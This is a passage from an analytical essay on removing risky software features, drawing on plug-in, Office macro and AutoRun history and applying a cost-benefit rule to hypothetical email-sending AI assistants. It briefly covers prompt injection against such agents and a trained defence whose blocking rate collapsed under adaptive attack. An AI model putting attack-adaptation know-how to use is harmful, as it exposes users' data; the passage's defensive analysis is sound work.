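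Google published usage figures for the affected plug-ins and updated them in Schuh's *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (2014). The table adds the two figures available from July 2012. Each figure is the share of Chrome users who loaded the plug-in over about a month.

| Plug-in | July 2012 | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlight | 26% | 15% | 13.3% | 11% |
| Java | 12% | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
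| Google Earth | – | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Unity | – | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Google Talk | – | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% |
| Facebook Video | – | 6% | 4.2% | 3% |

Google had hoped to finish removing the interface by the end of 2014, but use fell too slowly, as VentureBeat pointed out, and the removal took until September 2015. Google began blocking plug-ins by default in January 2014 but exempted the most popular ones, except Java, for another year. In April 2015 it switched off the interface for everyone, but let companies temporarily turn it back on while they waited for an essential plug-in to move to another technology. It removed that override in September.

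The withdrawal forced some plug-in makers to replace a whole product. Unity makes software that many studios use to build games, and its web player let people play those games in the browser. The company developed a way to export games to WebGL, a standard for drawing 3D graphics without a plug-in, and dropped the web player from its tools in 2016. Studios still had to rebuild each old game, which was impossible for those that had closed. No reliable public figure exists for what Unity or the studios spent or lost.

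Denmark's national login, NemID, had to replace its Java applet without interrupting service. Banks and public bodies had relied on NemID since 2010, so Danes had to keep the Java plug-in installed while security experts were telling people to remove it. In 2014, NemID's operator introduced a JavaScript version that needed no plug-in and also worked on phones and tablets. The operator, banks and public bodies had to keep the old login running while they tested and connected the new one. There is no reliable public figure for the total cost.

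Oracle removed the applet code much later, in Java 26, released in March 2026. It had marked the code as outdated in 2017 (Java 9), removed the applet testing tool in 2018 (Java 11), and formally warned in 2021 (Java 17) that it would delete the code. In 2025, Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager, without which applets could not run safely. In *Java 26 has removed Applet API, were there real production use cases*, a post on Oracle's forum, Zhao asked whether anyone had still depended on the applet code.

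By that point, removing the applet code could hurt very few people. In the formal proposal, *JEP 504* (Race, 2024), Race judged that the removal posed no substantial risk to users' applications, because browsers and recent versions of Java had already stopped running applets. The work for Oracle was larger than the harm to users. The team had to update thousands of its own tests, and Race's change notice *8359053* records 2,966 deleted lines across 86 files. Some programmers had used a small piece of the applet code to play audio in ordinary desktop programs, so Oracle added a replacement in Java 25. In the forum thread *MacOS JDK 26 Removed the applet class*, a user reported warning messages from a graphics library, but the program still worked, and the library's maintainer promised to remove the outdated calls.

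Oracle also still supports applets in updates to Java 8, which was first released in 2014, for the few organisations that have kept old browsers.

### What a usage figure leaves out

Google's percentages are the best public evidence of how much people depended on these features, but they don't directly measure what people lost when the features were removed. In August 2016 more than 90% of the Flash on the web loaded behind the scenes, for example to count visitors, so someone who "visited a site with Flash" may never have seen any. Chrome users probably lost nothing they wanted when Google blocked this content, and according to Google their pages loaded faster. The security journalist Brian Krebs told readers of Krebs on Security (2017) that they could probably do without Flash and not miss it.

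A low usage figure can make removal look less harmful than it is, because it doesn't measure how much the remaining users depend on the feature. By October 2014, only 3.7% of Chrome users worldwide were loading Java in a month. But until NemID's operator replaced its Java applet, Danes who lost Java also lost access to online banking and government services.

An AI developer can overestimate or underestimate what users would lose if a feature were removed. If an assistant adds unrequested pictures to its answers, a count of displayed images will overstate the loss. A count of users may understate it for an agent that operates a web browser, because its few regular users may include people who cannot use a mouse and rely on it to shop or fill in forms. Besides the number of users, a developer needs to know what they were doing with the feature and what they would do instead.

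### Substitutes, falling use and notice

These removals were practical mainly because substitutes existed. When Adobe announced the end of Flash, it said that HTML5, WebGL and WebAssembly, which lets browsers run fast compiled programs, now provided many of the functions that plug-ins had introduced. Six years earlier, Chambers had described how Flash would add a feature that browsers lacked, browser makers would copy it if it proved popular, and users would gradually stop needing Flash for it.

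The substitutes, such as HTML5 video, were safer because they rely on code that the browser maker maintains and can confine along with the rest of the page. Browsers still have flaws, but users no longer need a second large program that has its own update schedule and that any website can send instructions to.

Substitutes that worked for most people still did not cover some uses, and a few did not last. In 2013, Google recommended several alternatives for developers whose plug-ins did things that ordinary web pages could not. One was Native Client, Google's own system for running compiled programs in Chrome. Google later withdrew it in favour of WebAssembly, so developers who had moved to Native Client had to migrate again. A developer who recommends a substitute for an agent feature should therefore be willing to support it for years.

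Falling use helped because each year fewer people had work left to move, and those who remained had more examples to copy. Long notice spread the remaining cost over time. Adobe gave nearly three and a half years' notice, though it planned to move faster in countries where outdated and unlicensed copies of Flash were circulating. If organisations replace such applications about every eight years, and their replacement dates are evenly spread, roughly 43% of the applications would have been due for replacement in that time anyway. Removal would cost their owners little extra, as long as they knew not to choose Flash again. With six months' notice, the share would be about 6%.

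A long notice period leaves users exposed to security flaws for longer. Adobe kept issuing security patches until the end of 2020, but people who still ran Flash remained vulnerable to any flaw it had not yet fixed. Adobe could accept this because browsers already limited Flash to sites where the user clicked to allow it. A developer who finds an agent leaking private data cannot give customers three years to rebuild.

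### Did security only set the date?

A sceptic could argue that the market had already abandoned Flash and Java applets, and that security merely gave their owners a respectable reason to remove them. If so, we can learn little from these cases about removing a feature that people still want.

The sceptic is largely right about Flash on phones. Chambers explained the withdrawal without mentioning security, and Adobe told its investors that Apple's refusal was a factor. A blog post from the same week, *Adobe ends mobile Flash development* (2011), argued that web developers already had to build a version of everything without Flash for the iPhone, so they had little reason to build a Flash version too. Security still played some part, since Jobs had given it as one of Apple's reasons for refusing.

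The cause of desktop Flash's decline is harder to identify. Google introduced most of its restrictions during the same three years in which Flash fell from 80% to 17%. Publishers who knew that Chrome would soon hide Flash content behind a prompt had a strong reason to switch. Google's published figures are not enough to tell how many publishers left because of the restrictions and how many would have left anyway.

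Browser makers blocked Java because of the attacks, while almost 9% of Chrome users were still loading it every month. Between May and October 2014, Java use fell by almost half, a steeper drop than for any other plug-in in the table. Google had made its block harder to bypass that July, and Java was the only one of the six plug-ins without an exemption. Other causes may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the block drove people away.

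The final removals were therefore easy largely because the market had already shifted away from the features, but browser makers had begun restricting them for security reasons while many people still used them. An AI developer will often have to decide at that earlier stage. A popular agent feature today resembles Flash in 2012, when almost everyone used it, more than Flash in 2020. NemID is thus a better guide than Adobe's final shutdown to how difficult removal will be, because NemID's operator had to build a replacement while millions of people still depended on the original.

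## What removal prevents: Office macros and Windows AutoRun

Besides what users would lose, a developer has to estimate how much harm removing a feature would prevent. This is easy to overestimate, because attackers who lose one way in look for another. Displacement is the share of the prevented harm that returns through other routes. If blocking a feature stops 1,000 infections a month but attackers cause 300 more by other routes in response, displacement is 30% and the net reduction is 700 infections a month.

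Microsoft restricted two heavily abused features, and enough data exists to study what that prevented. In 2011 it stopped older versions of Windows from running programs automatically from USB sticks, and in 2022 it stopped Office from running macros in files from the internet. Each change switched a feature off by default for the riskiest source of files but let users switch it back on, so neither was a complete removal.

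### Why a one-click warning failed

Office macros, usually written in a language called VBA, automate repetitive tasks, but criminals also use them to install malware. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) describes a macro virus called Concept, first seen in 1995, that reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections by late 1997. Macro viruses later almost died out because criminals wanted to record keystrokes and steal card numbers, which VBA could not do. Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 11*, attributed only 0.3% of the infections they analysed in the first half of 2011 to macros.

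Macro attacks then came back, partly because criminals switched from emailing program files, which most people had learned not to open by about 2012. They realised that people still opened documents, and that a macro only had to download the real malware from a server and start it.

Office already displayed a yellow warning bar above documents containing macros, with a button that enabled them. Attackers put a picture in the document telling the reader to click the button, and disguised the document as an invoice or a court summons. Check Point, which began collecting these malicious documents in 2015, found hundreds of thousands. Microsoft, quoted by Thurrott, explained that the bar warned users but they "could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button".

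### The block and its two-week rollback

Windows attaches a tag called the Mark of the Web to browser downloads and email attachments. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office now runs macros in a marked file only if the file is in a folder that the user or employer has listed as trusted, a trusted publisher has signed the macros, the employer's policy allows them, or the user had enabled them in that file before Office began blocking macros by default. Otherwise it shows a red bar with no enable button. To run the macros anyway, the user has to save the file, open its properties and tick a box labelled "Unblock". An attacker can still ask a victim to do this, but has to talk them through several steps instead of one.

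Microsoft announced the macro block on 7 February 2022 and began releasing it to preview users on 12 April. On 6 July a customer asked in the announcement's comments whether the block had disappeared. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocks without telling customers* (2022), a Microsoft employee confirmed nine minutes later that a rollback had begun and apologised that it had started before any notice. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) reproduces the official statement of 11 July, in which Microsoft called the rollback temporary and said it would make changes "to enhance usability". Microsoft resumed the release on 20 July, and customers on the slowest update schedule received the block in January 2023.

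Microsoft did not say what customers had complained about. Office Watch suspected a serious bug, since large customers who disliked the block could already turn it off by policy, but those policies do not work in the business edition of Office that smaller firms use. The improvements Microsoft described when it resumed the block are a better clue. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) quotes a product manager saying that the company had rewritten its instructions to make the options clearer, for example for files on a network drive or on SharePoint, its document-sharing service. Office can treat a file on a company's own server as one from the internet if staff open it through the server's numerical address. Customers therefore most likely complained that legitimate macros had stopped working and that they could not tell which of several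 remedies applied to them.

These burdens came from adapting to the change and are separate from the value of the feature itself. Almost every customer could keep using macros, but first had to find the affected files and then move them or ask suppliers to sign them. One reader of the security company Sophos's news site described pasting a macro into an email as plain text and writing a page of instructions for a colleague. Such burdens were enough to make Microsoft suspend a change that security specialists had wanted for years. Microsoft resumed it two weeks later with clearer instructions, which it could have tested on small firms during the preview.

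### What Proofpoint counted

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) contains the best-known figures on attackers' response. Proofpoint, which filters email for businesses, found that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Their use of container files and Windows shortcuts together rose by nearly 175%, and their use of shortcuts alone by 1,675%. Container files, such as ZIP, RAR and ISO files, hold other files, and a shortcut, or LNK file, starts another program when opened.

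Attackers used containers to get around the block because Windows marked the container as coming from the internet but often left the document inside unmarked. Office then showed the old yellow bar with its button to enable macros. Attackers could also avoid macros altogether by putting a shortcut or a program in the container.

Proofpoint counts campaigns, which are sets of related malicious emails that its researchers have analysed by hand. A campaign of a thousand emails counts as much as one of a million, and the count does not show how many people each campaign infected. Computer Weekly's campaign figures are approximate.

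| Type of campaign | October 2021 | June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | Just under 70 | Just over 21 | About 49 fewer |
| Container files | About 70 | Close to 200 | About 125 more |
| Shortcut files | Fewer than 10 | Just over 70 | More than 60 more |

The 1,675% increase is so large because the starting number was small. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce exactly that figure. The percentages have very different starting points, so it makes no sense to subtract 66 from 175 or from 1,675. The campaign counts in the table's rows can also overlap, because a container may hold a shortcut or a document with macros. The VBA row omits campaigns that used Excel 4.0 macros, an older kind that Proofpoint included in its 66%.

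### Why attackers left before the block arrived

Most Office users still had the enable button when Proofpoint's period ended in June 2022, so the block itself can explain little of the fall. Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint told Computer Weekly that attackers began working on ways around the block as soon as Microsoft announced it. The dates fit her account, since at least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracked had started using shortcuts since February, and more than half of the 15 that used ISO files had adopted them after January. By 20 June, Ireland's national cyber security centre, NCSC Ireland (2022), had analysed an attack that used the new method. An HTML attachment created a ZIP file containing a disk image, and a shortcut in that image launched the malware.

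Microsoft had also announced a restriction on Excel 4.0 macros in October 2021, and Neowin's *Microsoft strangely backtracks on decision to block Office macros by default* dates its start to January 2022. This restriction was actually in force for much of the period and probably accounts for part of the combined 66% fall. It cannot directly account for the roughly 70% fall in VBA campaigns.

The activity of individual criminal groups complicates the comparison further. Use of Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because of the group behind the Emotet malware, Proofpoint thinks, and Emotet activity dropped the next month. WatchGuard (2022) also detected less malware overall in the second quarter of 2022 than at its peaks in early 2021, but a general decline would not explain why containers and shortcuts became more common at the same time. The most convincing explanation is therefore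 that the announcement was the main cause and the Excel 4.0 restriction contributed.

If so, attackers gave up macros because they believed Microsoft would go through with the block. That would also explain why they did not return to macros after the July rollback, which DeGrippo said had no notable impact. But five months' notice gave them time to practise with replacements, which they were already using when most users received the block.

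### Where the attackers went

Other companies also saw attackers move away from macros but were less sure that containers had fully replaced them. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Wixey examined detections by Sophos products from April to September 2022. Common Office formats declined and disk images rose until July, while common archives such as ZIP and RAR barely changed apart from a spike in September. He wrote that it was "hard to say" whether archives were making up for macros. HP's third-quarter figures suggest a clearer shift to archives. According to eSecurity Planet's *HP Wolf Warns of Surge in Malware Hidden in ZIP, RAR Files*, archives delivered 44% of malware and Office files 32%, the first time archives had led. But these are shares of a total that may have changed, and archives' share would rise if attackers used fewer Office files, even if they used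 no more archives.

Attackers' replacements for macros did not last long. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) describes Proofpoint's data up to March 2023, by which time macros had almost vanished from the campaigns Proofpoint tracked. Use of ISO files fell after a Microsoft update in November 2022 fixed part of the problem that had made them attractive. Use of shortcut files peaked in June and September 2022. Attackers then tried HTML smuggling, in which a web page attached to an email assembles the malware on the victim's computer, and PDF files containing links. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros used as many as six methods in a month. VirusTotal found that files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, were the strongest new format among malicious attachments in 2023. That same year, IBM saw macros, disk images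 and HTML smuggling decline as attackers turned to PDFs and web links.

Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* concludes that attackers had found no reliable technique that all of them could adopt. This is indirect evidence that the block did some lasting good, because criminals with a method as dependable as macros would have little reason to keep changing it. The new methods also tend to take more steps. Wixey points out that each extra step gives defenders another chance to stop the attack, although people may be less wary of an unfamiliar file type. Check Point hoped, but did not predict, that the added expense would make some low-end criminals give up, such as a Nigerian spammer it had studied who resented spending money on tools.

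Some attackers kept using Office documents but exploited programming mistakes in Office. BetaNews' *Cyber 'ad-versaries' adopt professional marketing techniques* (2024) reports HP data from the last quarter of 2023, in which at least 84% of attempted intrusions through spreadsheets and 73% of those through Word documents exploited such mistakes. This displacement partly helped defenders, because Microsoft can patch mistakes in its code, whereas it could not patch a user's willingness to click a button.

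There is no reliable public count of infections through email before and after the block. ESET's *Threat Report T3 2022* (2023) comes closest, comparing its detections in the last four months of 2022 with the previous four. Detections fell by 13.2% for all threats and by 44.8% for downloaders, which do the job malicious macros usually did. If attackers had fully replaced macros with other downloaders, downloader detections should not have fallen so far. But Emotet was largely quiet in those months, which may explain much of the drop, and email threats were still 30% more common than a year earlier. ESET also counted detections rather than successful infections.

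### AutoRun, where Microsoft counted infections

AutoRun let Windows start a program on a USB stick as soon as someone plugged it in. Worms, malware that copies itself from one computer to another, used AutoRun to spread without anyone opening a file. In *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, Shostack (2011) explained that Microsoft did not class its change to AutoRun as a security fix because AutoRun worked as its designers intended, and a security fix is supposed to close a flaw and all its known variants.

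Microsoft restricted AutoRun more slowly than it later restricted macros. In April 2009 it announced that Windows 7 would no longer run programs automatically from USB sticks, and that November it offered the same change as an optional download for older versions. It did not send the change to Windows XP and Vista through its normal update service until February 2011. The change did not cover CDs and DVDs, because Microsoft had not seen attackers use them, and the company provided a tool for anyone who wanted the old behaviour back. Users of some USB drives now had to start the installation program themselves. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports a Microsoft manager's explanation that the company had waited until the industry had moved to newer technology. The wait left users of older versions exposed unless they sought out the safer setting, and infections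 by malware that abused AutoRun peaked at about 1.8 million in June 2010.

Infections fell soon after the automatic update. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reports that between January and May 2011, infections fell by 62% on the supported version of XP and by 68% and 82% on two versions of Vista. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) instead compares May with 2010 rates, and reports that infections fell by 59% on XP and 74% on Vista. The Register's count of just over 400,000 infections in May implies a drop of about 78% from the June 2010 peak, but measuring from a peak exaggerates almost any improvement.

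These figures are more useful than Proofpoint's because they count infected computers. They come from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which checked more than 600 million computers a month for malware already on them. Counts of attempted attacks can hide large differences in harm. In early 2013, Microsoft (2013) found that computers running different versions of Windows encountered malware at roughly similar rates, between 12% and 20%, but those running XP were infected six times as often as those running Windows 8.

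The removal tool could not identify how each infection had arrived, so Microsoft counted all infections by malware families that used AutoRun, even though many of those families could also spread in other ways. This makes the cause less clear but helps account for displacement to other methods. If a worm could no longer use AutoRun and infected the same computer through a stolen password, the infection still counted. The falls of 62% to 82% therefore already account for any switching within those families, and miss only attackers who moved to other malware.

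Windows 7 already had the safer setting, so it provides a rough comparison group. Faulhaber and colleagues report how infections by Rimecud, one of the worms that used AutoRun most, changed on each system.

| System | Received the 2011 update | Change in Rimecud infections per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP SP3 | Yes | −2.7 |
| Windows Vista SP1 | Yes | −1.3 |
| Windows Vista SP2 | Yes | −2.2 |
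| Windows 7 | No, already had the setting | −0.1 |

Rimecud infections fell by an average of about 2.1 per thousand on the updated systems, 2.0 more than on Windows 7. But Windows 7 may have had too few infections to begin with to fall by two per thousand, which weakens the comparison. The speed of the drop after February is better evidence that the update caused it.

After the update, Microsoft also saw fewer attempted infections on computers that its security products already protected, because worms had fewer infected computers to spread from. A spokeswoman compared the effect to a reduction in "secondhand smoke".

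Some attackers adapted. Faulhaber and colleagues found that several malware families that had used AutoRun added an attack on a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons. Detections of that attack rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011, although the average affected computer reported it eight times, which inflated the total. Microsoft had patched the flaw in August 2010, so up-to-date computers were safe from it. Several other malware families became more common on XP and Vista in that quarter, yet overall infection rates on both systems fell. At least on those computers and in those months, other attacks fell well short of making up for the loss of AutoRun.

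By the first half of 2012, infections on XP were rising again. Dark Reading's *Windows 7 malware infection rates soar* reports an increase of about 10% from the last quarter of 2011, and CBS News' *Windows XP highly vulnerable to malware* attributes it to two other malware families. A delayed shift by attackers from AutoRun to other methods is unlikely to be the main cause, because Vista had received the same update and its infection rates fell by 33% to 43% over the same period.

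### How to estimate displacement

Estimating displacement, the share of prevented harm that shifts to other routes, requires one unit of harm, such as infected computers or stolen files, and two groups of users, only one of which loses the feature. Let P be the fall in harm through the removed feature, beyond any fall in the comparison group, and let N be the same measure for total harm through all routes. Displacement is then D = 1 − N/P.

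Suppose a developer blocks a feature on one group of computers but not on another. Infections through the feature fall from 10 to 4 per 1,000 computers in the first group and from 10 to 9 in the second, so the block prevented 6 − 1 = 5 infections through the feature (P = 5). Total infections fall from 30 to 27 per 1,000 in the first group and rise from 30 to 31 in the second, so the block prevented 3 + 1 = 4 infections overall (N = 4). Displacement is 1 − 4/5, or 20%.

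The comparison can be misleading if attackers who lose the feature start targeting people in the comparison group instead. Infections in that group then rise because of the removal, which makes the removal look more effective than it was. Worms can cause the opposite error, because the removal leaves fewer infected computers to spread them to the comparison group. The developer should therefore also check whether total harm fell across both groups.

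Proofpoint's campaign counts do not fit the formula, because they don't measure harm and have no comparison group. Putting them into it anyway gives 125 new container campaigns for 49 lost VBA campaigns, or displacement of about 250%. That would mean the block more than doubled the harm it was supposed to prevent, which is hard to believe. Assuming the macro announcements caused the whole increase in container campaigns, infections fell only if the average new campaign infected less than about 40% as many people as the average VBA campaign had (49/125 = 0.39). Counting the lost Excel 4.0 campaigns would raise this threshold, as would excluding any container campaigns that criminals would have run anyway. Nobody has published the success rates needed to tell whether infections fell, though the attackers' constant changes of method suggest that the new campaigns worked less well.

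Displacement was probably lower for AutoRun than for macros because a worm already circulating keeps using the route its author programmed, while a criminal who sends emails can change the attachment next week. Prompt injection is more like the macro case, since an attacker can rewrite the text for every attempt. An AI developer should therefore expect attackers to adapt quickly, and measure again some months after a removal. The trial withdrawal that shows how many customers cancel can also supply the comparison group. The developer should count actual data leaks through any route, since counting blocked injections would repeat the weakness in ESET's figures. Until it has such data, it can only calculate the net benefit with a low and a high guess for displacement and see whether the decision changes.

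## A rule for deciding, with worked numbers

Once a developer has diagnosed the flaw, priced the loss of the feature and estimated displacement, it still has to weigh them. The simplest way is to convert everything into a yearly cost in money and pick the option with the lower total. The inputs are rough, so the sum is mainly useful for showing which of them the decision depends on.

### The cost of keeping and the cost of removing

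Let H be the harm that attackers would do through the feature in a year if nobody defended it. A mitigation stops a share e of that harm and costs m a year to run. Keeping the feature with the mitigation therefore costs

(1 − e)H + m.

Removing the feature stops all the harm done through it, but a share d, the displacement, comes back by other routes. Users also lose V, the feature's yearly value beyond what a substitute gives them. Finally, there is the one-off cost of the change, such as rebuilding work that relied on the feature, and T is one year's share of it. Removal therefore costs

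dH + V + T.

The developer should remove the feature when keeping it costs more, which after moving dH to the left-hand side means when

(1 − e − d)H + m > V + T.

The left side is the yearly saving from removal. It equals the harm that the mitigation would have let through, minus the harm that returns by other routes, plus the money no longer spent on the mitigation. The right side is what people give up. Both sides should include costs to everyone, so H should include the harm to the bookkeeper's colleagues from having their salaries exposed, even if the developer never pays for it.

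### An email filter and a recipient check

Two hypothetical companies each sell an office assistant that sends email without asking the user. Both could replace this feature with one that writes drafts for the user to send. For each company, H is $10m, d is 0.1 and m is $0.5m. V is $0.6m. A one-off migration cost of $2m, spread over five years, makes T $0.4m, so V + T is $1m.

One company relies on a filter that looks for malicious text in incoming mail and stops 60% of the harm. The left side is (1 − 0.6 − 0.1) × $10m + $0.5m = $3.5m, well above $1m, so this company should remove the feature. Keeping it would cost $4.5m a year, and removing it would cost $2m.

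The other company uses a recipient check, software outside the model that blocks sending to any address the user has not approved. It stops 95% of the harm. The left side is now (1 − 0.95 − 0.1) × $10m + $0.5m = 0, so this company should keep the feature, at a cost of $1m a year instead of $2m.

Building its own recipient check is a better option for the filter company than removing the feature. The inequality compares removal with a single mitigation, so a developer should identify the best mitigation available before applying the inequality. If the check takes a year to build, removing the feature in the meantime is still worthwhile, because removal costs $2.6m, including the full $2m migration cost, and saves $3.5m. But if the check takes only six months, removal costs $2.3m and saves $1.75m, so the company does better to leave the filter in place while building the check. The break-even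 point is a little over eight months. Short removals make more sense if users can wait for the feature to return, because few will then pay to migrate.

### Which estimate matters most

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, to reverse each company's decision.

| Input | Starting value | Filter company should keep the feature if | Recipient-check company should remove it if |
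|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm stopped, e | 0.6 and 0.95 | e is above 0.85 | e is below 0.85 |
| Displacement, d | 0.1 | d is above 0.35 | Never; at zero the options tie |
| Harm with no defence, H | $10m | H is below about $1.7m | Never |
| Value and transition cost, V + T | $1m | V + T is above $3.5m | Never; at zero the options tie |
| Cost of mitigation, m | $0.5m | Never | m is above $1.5m |

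A one-percentage-point change in either e or d changes the saving from removal by $0.1m a year. But e usually matters more because developers know much less about it. The blocking rate of MetaSecAlign, a trained defence, fell from 0.98 to 0.04 once attackers adapted. If e fell that far, the saving would rise from slightly below zero to $9.1m, a bigger change than any plausible error in the other inputs would cause.

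The break-even value of e is 1 − d − (V + T − m)/H, which is 0.85 here. The last term shrinks as H grows, so the mitigation would have to stop 40% of the harm if H were $1m and 89.5% if H were $100m, which is almost as much as removal would stop. A developer with a very dangerous feature therefore gains little from estimating precisely what users would lose, and should spend the effort on testing the mitigation.

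Counting blocked attempts instead of prevented harm makes e look too high. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, would certainly succeed without a filter, and can do all the damage with one success, then a filter that stops 99% of attempts has an e of only about 0.37.

The other mistake is to ignore that a patch, like removal, can displace attackers. Criminals blocked by the recipient check may try something else. If a tenth of the harm the check stops comes back by other routes, its net e is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The saving from removal then rises from zero to $0.95m, just short of the $1m removal would cost. The company should still keep the feature, but the decision is much closer.

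### Rare disasters

An average can hide a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose $4m of the recipient-check company's H comes from ordinary leaks, and the other $6m comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that an attacker empties the accounts of many client firms on the same day, causing a $6bn loss. H is still $10m, and if the check stops 95% of both kinds of loss, the company should still keep the feature.

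An attacker who could steal billions will work much harder to get past the check, for example by taking over an approved address. If the check stops 95% of the ordinary harm but only 30% of the harm from large attacks, the harm left over is $0.2m from ordinary attacks plus $4.2m from large ones, or $4.4m. The overall e is then 0.56, and the company should remove the feature. Tests made up mostly of ordinary attacks would not reveal how much harm from large attacks the check fails to stop.

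The company also could not pay $6bn. A large insurer can treat a rare loss as a small yearly cost because it collects premiums from many customers over many years, but here the company would fail and its clients would go uncompensated. Before doing any sums, it seems sensible to keep the feature off if the worst plausible incident is more than the developer could pay for, unless a firm rule outside the model makes that incident impossible. One such rule is a daily cap on payments, which won't prevent small thefts but can reduce a possible $6bn loss to one the company would survive.

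### Harm that other people pay for

A developer that counts only its own losses may get a different answer. Suppose the filter company loses $1m a year if it removes the feature, because customers leave, but bears only a share s of the harm from leaks. Removal saves the company $3m × s + $0.5m a year, which is less than $1m when s is below one sixth. A company that bears 10% of the harm would keep the feature and be $0.2m a year better off, while everyone together would be $2.5m worse off.

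Fines and lawsuits can narrow this gap. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, allows fines of up to €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Regulation 2024/2847 amending the Cyber Resilience Act 2020/1828 including reporting obligations*. If removing the feature eliminated a one-in-fifty yearly chance of a €15m fine, removal would be worth another €0.3m a year to the company, enough to change its decision.

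### Waiting when e is unknown

Suppose the recipient-check company has not yet tested its check properly and thinks e is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.6. The expected saving from removal is halfway between zero and $3.5m, or $1.75m, so the company should remove the feature. Keeping it would make sense only if the company were more than about 71% sure that e is 0.95. Many developers would not want to rely on that much confidence in a defence that only their own staff had attacked.

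If an accurate test revealed the true value of e, the company could keep the feature in the good case, at a cost of $1m a year, and remove it in the bad case, at $2m. The average cost would be $1.5m a year, compared with $2m for removing the feature without testing. The test is therefore worth up to $0.5m a year, ignoring the cost of changing course.

The company must also decide whether to leave the feature on while the test runs. Over three months, leaving it on costs about $0.44m more in expected harm and running costs than switching it off, so a pause is better if users would lose less than that. If the draft-writing substitute isn't ready yet, their loss would be larger than an estimate based on V.

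The sum also leaves out a reason to favour the pause, which is that the company can switch the feature back on but cannot make leaked salaries secret again. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974, writing about the development of wild land, that waiting has extra value when a step cannot be undone and better information is on the way. This clearly favours delay for a feature that is not yet on the market. The argument is weaker for an established feature because removing it may also be hard to undo, since customers who have rebuilt their work around a competitor's product may never come back.

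### What safety engineers would do

Several established standards cover the same choice without numbers. The hierarchy of controls, NIOSH's workplace safety ranking, favours removal for both companies, with drafts as the safer substitute. It ranks measures only by how well they control a hazard, without counting the feature's value. NIOSH puts elimination first because no exposure can occur afterwards, but here displacement means that some harm continues after removal. On the original figures, removal leaves $1m of harm a year and the recipient check leaves $0.5m, so the usual reason for preferring elimination does not apply.

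The ranking is more useful for comparing the two mitigations. According to NIOSH, the most effective engineering controls block a hazard at its source, need little action from users and prevent users from tampering with them. The recipient check has most of these qualities, although a careless user can still approve a bad address. NIOSH considers even low-ranked measures, which here would include approval prompts, useful while an employer puts something better in place.

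*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles, which are reproduced in their original wording in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*. One of them, least privilege, is that every program should run with only the privileges it needs for its job. An assistant asked to summarise a mailbox would therefore have no power to send email. If a user asks it to answer a customer, it needs some power to send, but least privilege alone does not determine how much.

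Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, separates the two companies. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access unless there was a reason to allow it. They argued that a mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, so people notice it quickly. In a system that allows everything except what it recognises as bad, a mistake lets an intruder in and may go unnoticed. The filter is the second kind of system. The recipient check refuses by default, so an error in it will usually lead to a complaint from a user whose email did not go out. By this principle, the filter company should withdraw or redesign unattended sending, and the recipient-check company may keep it. The formula gives the same answers, but applying the principle doesn't require an estimate of e.

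NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes one called "least functionality". An organisation using it configures a system to provide only the capabilities essential to the organisation's mission, and prohibits or restricts functions it has listed as risky. Under an optional addition, the organisation also reviews the system regularly and disables or removes functions it judges unnecessary or insecure.

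The result depends on what the organisation calls essential. An accounting firm whose staff can easily send their own drafts would struggle to call unattended sending essential, so it would switch the feature off in both products. A firm that answers thousands of routine customer emails overnight could justify keeping the recipient-check version. In the filter version, the same function would be essential but insecure, and the control gives no rule for weighing the need against the risk. Its general approach does favour the recipient check, because under another of its optional additions, organisations block all software they have not specifically authorised.

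NIST wrote the catalogue for organisations that run systems, so it leaves the decision with the customer. This suits a feature that some customers need and others don't, provided the developer has built a switch that really disables it. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI, but according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the versions for single agents and groups of agents were still only proposals in October 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that US agencies now have to use for AI.)

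### What a US court would ask

The Learned Hand formula is the closest legal analogue of the inequality. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if B, the burden of adequate precautions, was less than P × L, the probability of an accident times the size of the loss.

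Here the precaution is removal. Its burden is V + T minus m, which the developer no longer spends, or $0.5 million for both companies. For the filter company, removal would prevent a net $3 million of harm, so keeping the feature would be negligent. For the recipient-check company, removal would prevent no net harm, so keeping the feature would be reasonable. This is the same inequality with m moved to the other side, so the answers match. The legal version does count harm to outsiders, but they have to discover the leak, trace it to the assistant and sue. Courts also more often ask juries about reasonable care in general than give them a formula.

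US product liability law has a different test. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a widely used summary of that law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and not using that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Some states use other tests, such as whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

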